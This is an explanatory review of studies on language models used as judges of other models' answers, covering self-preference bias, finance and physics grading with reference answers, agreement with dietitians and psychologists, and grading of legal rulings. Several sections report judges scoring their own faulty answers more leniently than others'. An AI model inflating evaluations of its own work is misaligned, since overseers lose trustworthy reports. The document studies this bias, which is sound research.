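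The weak point is the measure of quality, which came from models rather than people. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that defined "equal". If both underrated a model's answers, that model would seem to favour itself even if its verdicts were right. Yang and colleagues had three human experts check a deliberately difficult sample, and the experts agreed with the classification in 80% of cases. This supports the overall pattern reasonably well, but probably not small differences between models.

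Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed answers that had failed these checks, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

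On simple instructions, most of the ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly different from 1. On code, some judges had much larger ratios: 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss 120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 made so few mistakes on other models' code that a modest number on its own code produced a high ratio. It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

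The cause may also be a lack of knowledge rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. This would distort its scores most for its own answers, just as favouritism would. Prompting the judge to be impartial will not correct the misunderstanding, but giving it the result of running the code would.

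The two studies' results also differ for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which disfavoured its own chat answers but was too lenient with its own faulty code. As with position bias, the result for one kind of task does not predict the result for another.

The effect can be large enough to matter when comparing leading models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. For some judges the distortion reached 10 points, which may be more than the difference between two competing models' scores. The standard was a majority vote of five models, so these figures measure how far a judge departs from other judges, not from physicians.

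Some ways of setting up the judging reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that it was strongest in pairwise comparisons, where a judge sees its own answer next to another model's, and weaker when the judge scored answers separately or against a rubric. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise format but had the judge decide separately which answer was more relevant, accurate, deep, logical and clear, then took the majority of the five decisions as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among strongly biased models.

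The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. This avoids the clearest cases, but many models learn from text that other companies' models wrote, and there is no agreed way to tell how closely two models are related.

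## Finance: judges grading questions they cannot answer

A judge that does not know the answer to a question has little basis for deciding whether another model's answer is right. Finance is a good field for testing how much this matters, because many questions have one correct answer that takes professional training to find. The evidence mostly shows that judges are less reliable on questions they cannot answer. But judges have also accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer, and have sometimes recognized a correct solution to a problem they could not solve.

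GPT-4's grading failures in the 2023 mathematics test came at least partly from not using knowledge it already had. Solving each problem before grading cut its failures from 14 in 20 trials to 6, but it could still see the candidates' answers and sometimes copied their mistakes into its own working. Zheng and colleagues therefore had it solve each problem without seeing those answers, then added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference answer. This cut the failures to 3 without giving GPT-4 any new knowledge.

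This remedy works only if the judge's own solution is right, and ten questions were too few to show what happens when the solution is wrong.

### 160 finance questions and 1,200 answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *No Free Labels* (2025). Analysts at a financial services company wrote their question set, BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a full answer to each of the 160. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The judges tested are models from 2024, although the paper was revised in April 2026.

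Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, producing 1,200 answers. Three people labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They labelled an answer "incorrect" if any part of it was wrong. The labelled answers form a second dataset, VERDICTS.

The three labellers did not always agree, even though they had the reference answer. They all gave the same definite label to 54% of the answers. Another 14% had no majority for either "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers excluded these as ambiguous. In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, for example, GPT-4o's explanation of two kinds of pension plan received one "correct" and two "not sure". The judges therefore graded only the clearer cases, which probably raised their agreement with the experts.

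Five of the six models also served as judges. In single-answer grading, they labelled one answer correct or incorrect. In pairwise comparison, they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, in both orders, with reversals counted as ties. The researchers varied what the judge had to grade against:

- no reference answer
- the judge's own answer to the question, which nobody had checked
- the expert's answer
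- a version of the expert's answer that a person had edited to reach a wrong result in the same style

Whenever there was a reference, the prompt told the judge that it was always correct.

### A lease on telephones

In one question, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

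Normally, IFRS 16 requires a company to put a lease on its balance sheet, as an asset and a debt. There is an exception for items of low value, and the standard names telephones as an example. Abigail can therefore treat the payments as an expense and spread them evenly over the lease, whenever she actually pays:

total payments = 3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000 = $21,000

expense per year = 21,000 / 2 = $10,500

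expense for nine months of 2023 = 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

expense not yet paid = 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875

A candidate model might miss the exception and put the lease on the balance sheet. Its arithmetic could be flawless, and the same treatment would be right for an office building, so a judge that also doesn't know about the exception could easily pass the answer. If the prompt includes the expert's answer, the judge only has to check whether the candidate reached $7,875 and $4,875 by a valid method. But if the prompt includes the judge's own mistaken answer, the judge may reject a correct one.

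### What the reference changed

This table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) in pairwise comparison. The first three columns of figures cover questions the judge answered correctly as a candidate, and the last three cover questions it got wrong.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: expert's answer | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: expert's answer |
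|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not. Replacing that reference with the expert's answer raised the 0.16 to 0.83. The same change raised the kappa of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from chance level to 0.75.

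Using a judge's own answer as a reference helps when the answer is right and tends to hurt when it is wrong, although some of the drops in the table are within the margin of error. The average can hide this. Across all the single answers, the method raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.47 to 0.52, but on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, kappa was no better with the reference (0.13) than without it (0.16).

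A correct reference can matter more than the choice of judge. On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. In pairwise comparison, even the weakest judge did better than any of the other automatic methods Krumdick and colleagues tried when it had expert references. The best of those methods, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, had a kappa of 0.44.

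GPT-4o graded worse on the questions it got wrong mainly because it didn't have the right answer. Once it had the expert's solution, it graded the same answers well. These questions are probably harder for everyone, so they might also be harder to grade, but this can explain only a small part of the drop.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the people who labelled the answers had the same references and were told to treat them as correct even if they found an error. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come only from the judge and the people grading against the same references.

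References do not have to be written by people. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared expert-written references with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. The five judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they used the experts' answers, 0.61 when they used the checked ones, and 0.46 when they had no reference. Checking an answer usually takes less work than writing one, so this could make references much cheaper to produce. However, using a judge's own answer as the reference increases self-preference. The judges wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, and the gap was especially large when the reference was their own answer or when they had no reference.

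### Is judging as hard as solving?

The finance results suggest that a model judges about as well as it answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

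GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs, which the paper describes as slightly better than random guessing. That seems a little harsh, because a judge had to choose correctly with the two answers presented in both orders. A judge that guessed at random each time would do so in only 25% of pairs.

Tan and colleagues also had models solve the same problems themselves:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
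|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

The models' overall scores for solving and judging are close, but the results vary by subject. In mathematics, the models were better at judging, perhaps because noticing a wrong step can be easier than finding the right one. In coding, they were much better at solving. A program can look right and still fail on an unusual input, and these judges could read the code but not run it.

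The claim that a judge cannot grade what it does not know is too strong. On finance questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.30, which is low but above chance. Being able to solve a problem is also not enough to grade it reliably, as the coding results and GPT-4's mathematics errors in 2023 both show.

### Stronger judges and stronger candidates

The problem should shrink as models improve, because a stronger judge can answer more questions, and scores on JudgeBench support this. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 80.9% at its highest setting. In the 2026 retest by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, which means it chose correctly in about 94% of cases if the right answer appeared equally often in each position.

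However, these pairs contain the mistakes of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it is less clear how well a 2026 judge would catch the mistakes of a 2026 candidate. Tan and colleagues also made 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% of its own. Part of this drop comes from the method, which keeps only questions that the answering model sometimes gets wrong. But a developer who uses a model to grade its own answers faces much the same problem.

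A judge's score is less reliable when a larger share of the candidate's mistakes are on questions the judge cannot answer. Suppose a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions. A candidate that gets 60 right makes 40 mistakes, at most 10 of them on questions the judge cannot answer. A candidate as good as the judge makes only 10 mistakes, but all of them could be on those 10 questions. The judge might then miss most of them and report a nearly perfect score. A judge no better than the candidate can also save only a limited amount of human labelling (see the section on checking a judge).

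Answering and judging are still partly separate skills in newer models. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on generated conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th, below the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Opus 4.7 generated the conversations, it rose to third. In JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on material it had written. The two tests build their pairs differently, so a judge's rank may depend on which model wrote the test material and on the method used.

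Many evaluations still use a judge that is weaker than the candidates because it is cheaper. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade three newer models, including GPT-5.4. To check whether the choice of judge mattered, the researchers regraded all 615 questions with two other small models, and all three judges ranked the candidates in the same order. This agreement supports the ranking of those three candidates, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because small models may share many gaps in knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges' scores does not remove an error they share.

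A more recent finance study suggests that stronger judges still need help from experts. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gave models 25 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company, which took finance professionals about 18 hours each on average. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could read the spreadsheets and look up company filings. When it had only a general scoring guide written by someone without financial expertise, its scores correlated with the experts' grades at 0.20. With the experts' detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, though the judge still scored the models' work too generously.

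Experts graded only ten of the tasks, so both correlations are rough. It is also unclear why the rubric helped, because it specified both what a sound financial model contains and how many points to deduct for each fault. Sonnet 4.6 may already have had much of the financial knowledge but lacked the experts' marking standards.

### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers make a judge more accurate only if they are correct. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, they found that 15 were faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3):

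area = ½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3

In its reference answer, GPT-4 changed the first −3 to +3, calculated an area of 0 and wrote that the three points lie on a line. A judge that followed this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

In the finance study, giving judges a deliberately wrong reference largely cancelled the benefit of knowing the answer. On questions the judges had answered correctly themselves, a wrong reference lowered their average kappa from 0.56 to 0.22, which is also what they scored with no reference on questions they had got wrong.

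Only GPT-4o ever identified an error in a planted reference and passed a correct answer, and it did so only occasionally. It had been instructed to treat the reference as always right. In one case, the reference had confused annuities, which are insurance products that pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts, which hold a person's savings. Most of the other cases in which a judge passed an answer that contradicted a wrong reference were mistakes, such as describing the two as in agreement.

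When the answer is short and the reference answer is right, newer judges make very few mistakes. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 to check answers to mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. A simple program could also check 70,431 of these answers, and its verdict matched GPT-5's on 99.3% of them. For questions like these, the quality of the reference answers now matters more than the judge's ability to apply them.

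*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks in which physicists examined 308 model answers that had been marked wrong. Only 19 were real mistakes. In 194 cases, the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Most of those 95 came from two benchmarks that use fixed rules instead of an LLM judge to grade answers. One rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

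An LLM judge graded answers to the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. Physicists audited 98 questions on which the judge had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They found that the judge was at fault in 4 cases, the model was at fault in 8, and the question or reference answer was faulty in the other 86. The physicists looked only at questions the model seemed to have failed, where faulty questions are bound to collect, so this does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty.

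As candidates improve, wrong reference answers cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and the judge fails every answer that differs from the reference. A candidate that answers 60% of the questions correctly will fail about 43, and about 3 of those failed answers will be right. A candidate that answers 98% correctly will fail about 7, and about 5 of those will be right. These references are good enough to grade the weaker candidate, but they will mislead anyone who studies the stronger one's errors.

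Having experts write the reference answers does not solve this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. It avoided using an LLM judge, which would add another source of error, and asked for numerical answers that a program could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answers turned out to be right, bringing its final score to 49 of 50.

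In both physics studies, experts used a strong model's disagreements with the references to decide where to look for errors. This saved them from rechecking every reference. But if experts review only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can only raise the model's score. They will also miss mistakes that the model and the reference share. Shared mistakes are unlikely when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, but more likely when a model wrote the reference, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench.

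A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges relying only on a reference gave low scores to correct answers it omitted. This is less of a problem for Abigail's lease, where the accounts must show particular figures, than for requests for advice that could have several good answers, such as the ones dietitians assess.

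## Dietetics and psychology: a judge closer to lay people than to experts

Advice on diet or mental health can be good in several ways, so a judge often has no single reference answer to check against. It has to find an answer's faults and decide how much each good quality counts. Szymanski and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this in 2024 (final version published in 2025). GPT-4 agreed with dietitians and clinical psychologists on about two thirds of the questions, and later papers cite this as evidence that LLM judges do worse in specialist fields. The warning is reasonable, but the figure comes from 50 questions and a 2023 model, and the reason for the disagreement is still uncertain.

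### Twenty-five questions in each field

The study had 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answered each question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the answers in their own field, said which answer they preferred overall, and answered questions about particular aspects, such as clarity. GPT-4 made the same comparisons, once with a general prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert in the field. In a follow-up, lay people also compared the answers.

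| Agreement on overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, general prompt | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, expert prompt | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's 80% agreement with lay people is close to the 85% that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people on ordinary chat questions, excluding ties. GPT-4 therefore predicted lay people's choices about as well as usual, and did worse only when the people were experts.

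With 25 questions per field, each question changes the agreement rate by four percentage points. In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 16 questions with the general prompt and 17 with the expert prompt. In mental health, it agreed on 15 and 16. A 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 25 runs from about 48% to 83%, which includes both the 50% expected from random choice and the experts' own 75% agreement rate. The evidence that GPT-4 agrees more with lay people than with experts is a little firmer because the difference appears in both fields. Across the two fields, GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 40 of 50 questions and with experts on 31 or 33, depending on the prompt.

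Chance agreement may also have been higher than 50%. GPT-4o is much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the judge and the experts may both have preferred its answers most of the time. If each chose GPT-4o on 70% of the questions, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% by chance. Kappa would then be only 0.24 for an agreement rate of 68%, and 0.40 for the dietitians' 75%.

### What the experts saw differently

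The written explanations suggest two kinds of disagreement. Experts objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 had overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to call an answer clearer when it gave more detail, while for the experts a clear answer was brief and suited the client.

Suppose a client has both diabetes and kidney disease, and one of two answers recommends whole grains and legumes, which is standard advice for diabetes. But Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* that these foods are sources of phosphorus and potassium, which people with kidney disease may need to limit. A judge without this information may choose the dangerous answer, and adding the information to its prompt could correct the mistake.

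Suppose both answers are safe, but one explains the diet in six paragraphs and the other in five lines that the client could stick on the fridge. A judge with all the dietitian's knowledge may still pick the long answer because it gives completeness more weight. In that case, more facts about nutrition would not change its verdict, but a criterion such as "short enough for this client to follow" might.

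When a judge fails to flag outdated advice, its explanation doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. One way to find out is to ask the judge about that advice separately, as Zheng and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

Experts also bring in considerations that aren't in the question. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), the same research group had experts, lay people and language models write criteria for judging answers. The nutrition experts drew on dietary science and strategies for changing behaviour, and they repeatedly brought up the reader's needs. A judge given only the question and two answers has to supply these considerations itself.

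Sometimes the judge lacks information that training could not have given it. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to grade answers about the nutrition reports of Indonesian hospital patients. A dietitian and two nutritionists then rescored 50 of the answers and found two that described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no weight history. GPT-4o-mini had given these answers 4 out of 5 for factuality and 5 out of 5 for safety. It had compared them with a reference answer, which could not show that the patient's record didn't support the claim.

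The raters also noticed mistakes in professional format. Dietitians write a nutrition diagnosis in three parts, abbreviated PES, in which the S stands for signs and symptoms. Some answers expanded the S as *solusi*, Indonesian for "solution". None of the study's automatic measures, including the judge, detected this kind of mistake.

### Telling the judge to act as an expert

With the expert prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on one more question in each field. That difference is too small to show that the prompt helped, because a judge's verdict on a close pair can change with something as minor as the order of the answers.

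Telling a model to act as a dietitian might lead it to use facts about nutrition that it would otherwise ignore, but gives it no new ones. It might also change which qualities the model favours. Some evidence for this comes from models that write advice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

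Both personas made the replies more soothing. As a therapist, the model also did more to suggest other ways of seeing the situation and less to endorse the poster's own view of events. As a friend, it did the reverse. These last two effects were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the model was writing replies rather than judging them. Still, they make it plausible that a persona can shift a judge's priorities. If so, an expert persona would help more with the disagreement about clarity than with the outdated advice.

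Giving the judge a detailed description of what experts look for probably helps more than giving it only an expert's job title. In the finance study by Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, the experts' own rubric brought the judge's grades much closer to theirs.

### How far the judge was from a single expert

The small difference between GPT-4's 68% and the dietitians' 75% may be misleading, because the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. All of GPT-4's percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 25, as we would expect if its verdict on each question was compared with one combined verdict from the experts. The dietitians' 75% would mean 18.75 questions, so it is more likely an average over pairs of dietitians. If so, the comparison favours GPT-4, because a combined verdict is easier to match than one person's.

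In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer way to compare judges with people. They leave out each human rater in turn, measure how well that person matches the combined rating of the others, and then test the judge against a similar combined rating. They applied this method to three sets of human ratings, covering code summaries, notes on code changes and code readability. The best judges from the original studies all scored below the left-out humans overall, although some had seemed better than people on the items that people disputed most.

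The published figures allow a rough version of this test for the dietitians. Suppose that there are only two possible verdicts and that each dietitian sides with the more common one with probability p, the same for every question. Two dietitians agree if both side with it or both go against it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.85

A single dietitian would then match the combined verdict on about 85% of questions, while GPT-4 with the expert prompt matched it on 68%, so the gap would be 17 points instead of 7. If the dietitians were unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, the 85% could fall as low as 75%, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 17 points. The same calculation for the psychologists gives a gap of 8 to 19 points.

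### Did GPT-4 learn the taste of lay people?

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the cause is preference training, which shifts a model toward the answers its human raters liked. If most of those raters are not specialists, the model learns what lay people like. If it also judges by those preferences, its verdicts will differ from those of experts wherever experts and lay people prefer different answers.

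Each step is plausible, but some are easier to support than others. Companies often do not disclose who their raters were. Another assumption is that training a model to write a certain way makes it judge by the same standard.

In the lay follow-up, GPT-4's verdicts were closer to lay people's than to experts', as the explanation predicts. This supports only the end of the argument, because the same would happen if GPT-4 and the lay people had both missed the outdated advice. They would then have chosen by what they could see, such as fluency, detail and tone, and would often have agreed even if GPT-4 had never gone through preference training. A better test would compare the same model before and after that training, or compare a copy trained on lay people's preferences with one trained on experts'.

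There is some evidence that newer judges also agree more with lay people than with experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used answer pairs that both crowdworkers and screened experts had rated. Three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, each judged 2,500 pairs in both orders. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included every pair, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges they were no longer clearly different from zero.

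Jha also names crowd-made training data as a possible cause, but calls it "a hypothesis, not a finding", because Jha had no information about the data behind any of the three models. The judge least sensitive to the order of the answers leaned least toward the crowd. Jha withdrew an earlier explanation, that random errors in the ratings had weakened the effect, because it predicted the opposite.

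*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that other studies found judges closer to experts, for instance on summaries. Chi and colleagues found the same in emotional support, which is much more like the psychology half of the 2024 study. Their judges were Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, both 2026 models. Both models, along with two clinically trained raters and a group of lay people, looked for the same nine behaviours in replies to Reddit posts. The researchers grouped these behaviours into soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the poster's interpretation or moral judgement).

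This table shows how closely the judges and the lay people matched the average of the two trained raters, as a weighted kappa on about 60 replies:

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay people, average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The comparison between judges and lay people is fair because both are measured against the same target. Comparing the judges with the trained raters is harder. The two raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsing, but Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the judges better than the raters, since an average is easier to match. The sample was also small, and the researchers had used Qwen's scores to include replies with both little and much endorsing. That selection may have raised the agreement figures, though Claude, whose scores weren't used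 for it, did about as well.

Even when lay people were looking for endorsing, a majority of them identified it in only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Training a judge to predict such ratings would do little to teach it to distinguish the two.

These 2026 judges had also had preference training, so that training does not always make a model judge like a lay person. The task may explain much of the difference. GPT-4 had to say which answer was better, which leaves room for taste. The later judges had to decide whether a reply contained a particular behaviour, using definitions the researchers had developed with a clinical psychologist. These judges were also much newer models, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the definitions.

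### Why 68% is not a ceiling

What counts as good agreement between a judge and experts depends on how often the experts agree with each other. The 64% to 68% from 2024 is therefore not a general limit for judges in specialist fields, although it is sometimes taken as one. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while those experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. GPT-4 had the same 68% agreement with dietitians, but the dietitians agreed with each other more often than that. GPT-5.5's lead over the experts is uncertain because it comes from ten pairs of reports.

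Agreement with people also depends on which model is the judge. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several judges score 72 research ideas. Stronger judges correlated better with the experts, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. But on the software ratings, He and colleagues found no consistent gain from replacing the original judges, which included GPT-4, with stronger models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5).

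Even within mental health, results vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a correlation with experts of 0.48 for GPT-4o on the safety of counselling replies, but 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 on one part of a different psychosocial safety rubric. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three model judges applied clinicians' criteria to replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the figure for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Agreement was highest on whether the reply had failed to refer the user to help, which is easy to check in the text.

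No one seems to have repeated the 2024 study exactly with a newer judge. The closest is Göz and colleagues' study of dietary advice for invented patients with one, two or three illnesses. Three or four judges graded each answer. The judges included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none graded a model from its own company. They used checklists approved by a dietitian, with items such as a protein target of 0.55 to 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight, or no bulgur or bread for a patient with celiac disease. The dietitian then graded 24 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the panel's final verdict on 271 of 300 checklist items (90%, weighted kappa 0.87).

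This task is much easier than the one GPT-4 was given in 2024, because the checklist supplied most of the knowledge and the weight of each point. The only human grader was the dietitian who had approved the checklist's contents, so the judges might have agreed less with another dietitian, and there is no figure for how often two dietitians would agree. The result shows that judges can closely apply one expert's standard once it is written down. Whether they would choose the same answer as a dietitian if they had no checklist remains untested.

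Safety is harder to reduce to a checklist. Göz and colleagues also asked each judge to list any advice that could harm the patient. The judges agreed unanimously on whether an answer contained a critical danger in only 45% of cases. By majority vote, they still flagged all eight answers that the dietitian considered dangerous, and just one of the other 16. In the Indonesian study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts on factuality almost as closely as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.78, but its kappa on safety was only 0.13. The experts' kappa with one another on safety was only 0.16, so even a better judge could not have matched them all. Experts in this field will have to agree more closely on what they consider unsafe before anyone can test a judge of safety.

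## Local law and company rules: judges that lack the standard or fail to apply it

Much of what dietitians know is in textbooks and published guidelines, which were probably in a general language model's training data. Other standards are harder for a model to learn because they are too new, apply in only one place, or belong to a company that never published them. Putting the missing document in the judge's prompt has worked well for short answers. With longer texts and whole policy documents, judges given the standard have still passed bad work or failed good work.

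### Recent, local and private knowledge

Some rules changed too recently for a model to have learned them properly. In 2022, for example, South Korea split its national fire safety code into two new ones. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4o often give the obsolete standards, and that search engines tend to rank the outdated pages highest. A judge with this gap could mark an up-to-date answer wrong for contradicting the old code.

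Local knowledge covers rules and terms that hold in one country or region. One question in the Korean study is how to measure the area of a floor with an open corridor along one side. The area determines whether the floor is legally "windowless", in which case the owner must install extra equipment such as sprinklers. A floor is windowless if its usable openings make up no more than 1/30 of its area, or about 34 square metres on this floor of 1,015. The fire-safety decree leaves the definition of area to a building decree, which requires measuring from the centrelines of the walls. A judge therefore needs the building decree's rule as well to check whether an answer has measured the floor correctly.

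A judge model may also fail to notice that a rule it needs is missing. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions, then gave five models only one of the two. GPT-4o chose the right answer, "cannot be determined", 72% of the time, and four open models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of the open models better at answering when they had both provisions, but worse at recognizing that one was missing. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge given only some of the rules could easily make the same mistake.

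Private knowledge includes a company's refund policy or a school's rules for how a chatbot should talk to pupils. These may never have been online, so even a much better model would lack them unless someone put them in the prompt.

### Three rulings in a Polish examination

The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts in Poland. Lawyers who want to join it take an official examination that includes a 50-question test and a written ruling on a case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take both parts under the human candidates' time limits. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, an open model from Poland, and all three could search a collection of statutes, commentary and past rulings.

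The official examining committee graded the three rulings by its usual criteria, with 90 points for legal substance and 10 for language. A candidate needs 50 points to pass and must not make any fundamental error.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then graded the same rulings. Its prompt assigned it the role of a senior adjudicator and listed the criteria, with the maximum points for each. The prompt also contained an answer key of twelve points, which gave the correct outcome and most of the relevant articles of law. Finding the errors in a ruling therefore did not require knowledge of Polish procurement law.

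Each cell shows the committee's points, then the judge's:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the decision (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
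| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The judge gave all three models comfortable passing scores. The committee failed all three and would have disqualified them for fundamental errors whatever their scores. It scored the best ruling 29 points above the worst and ranked GPT-4.1 first, while the judge put all three within 5 points of one another and ranked Claude first.

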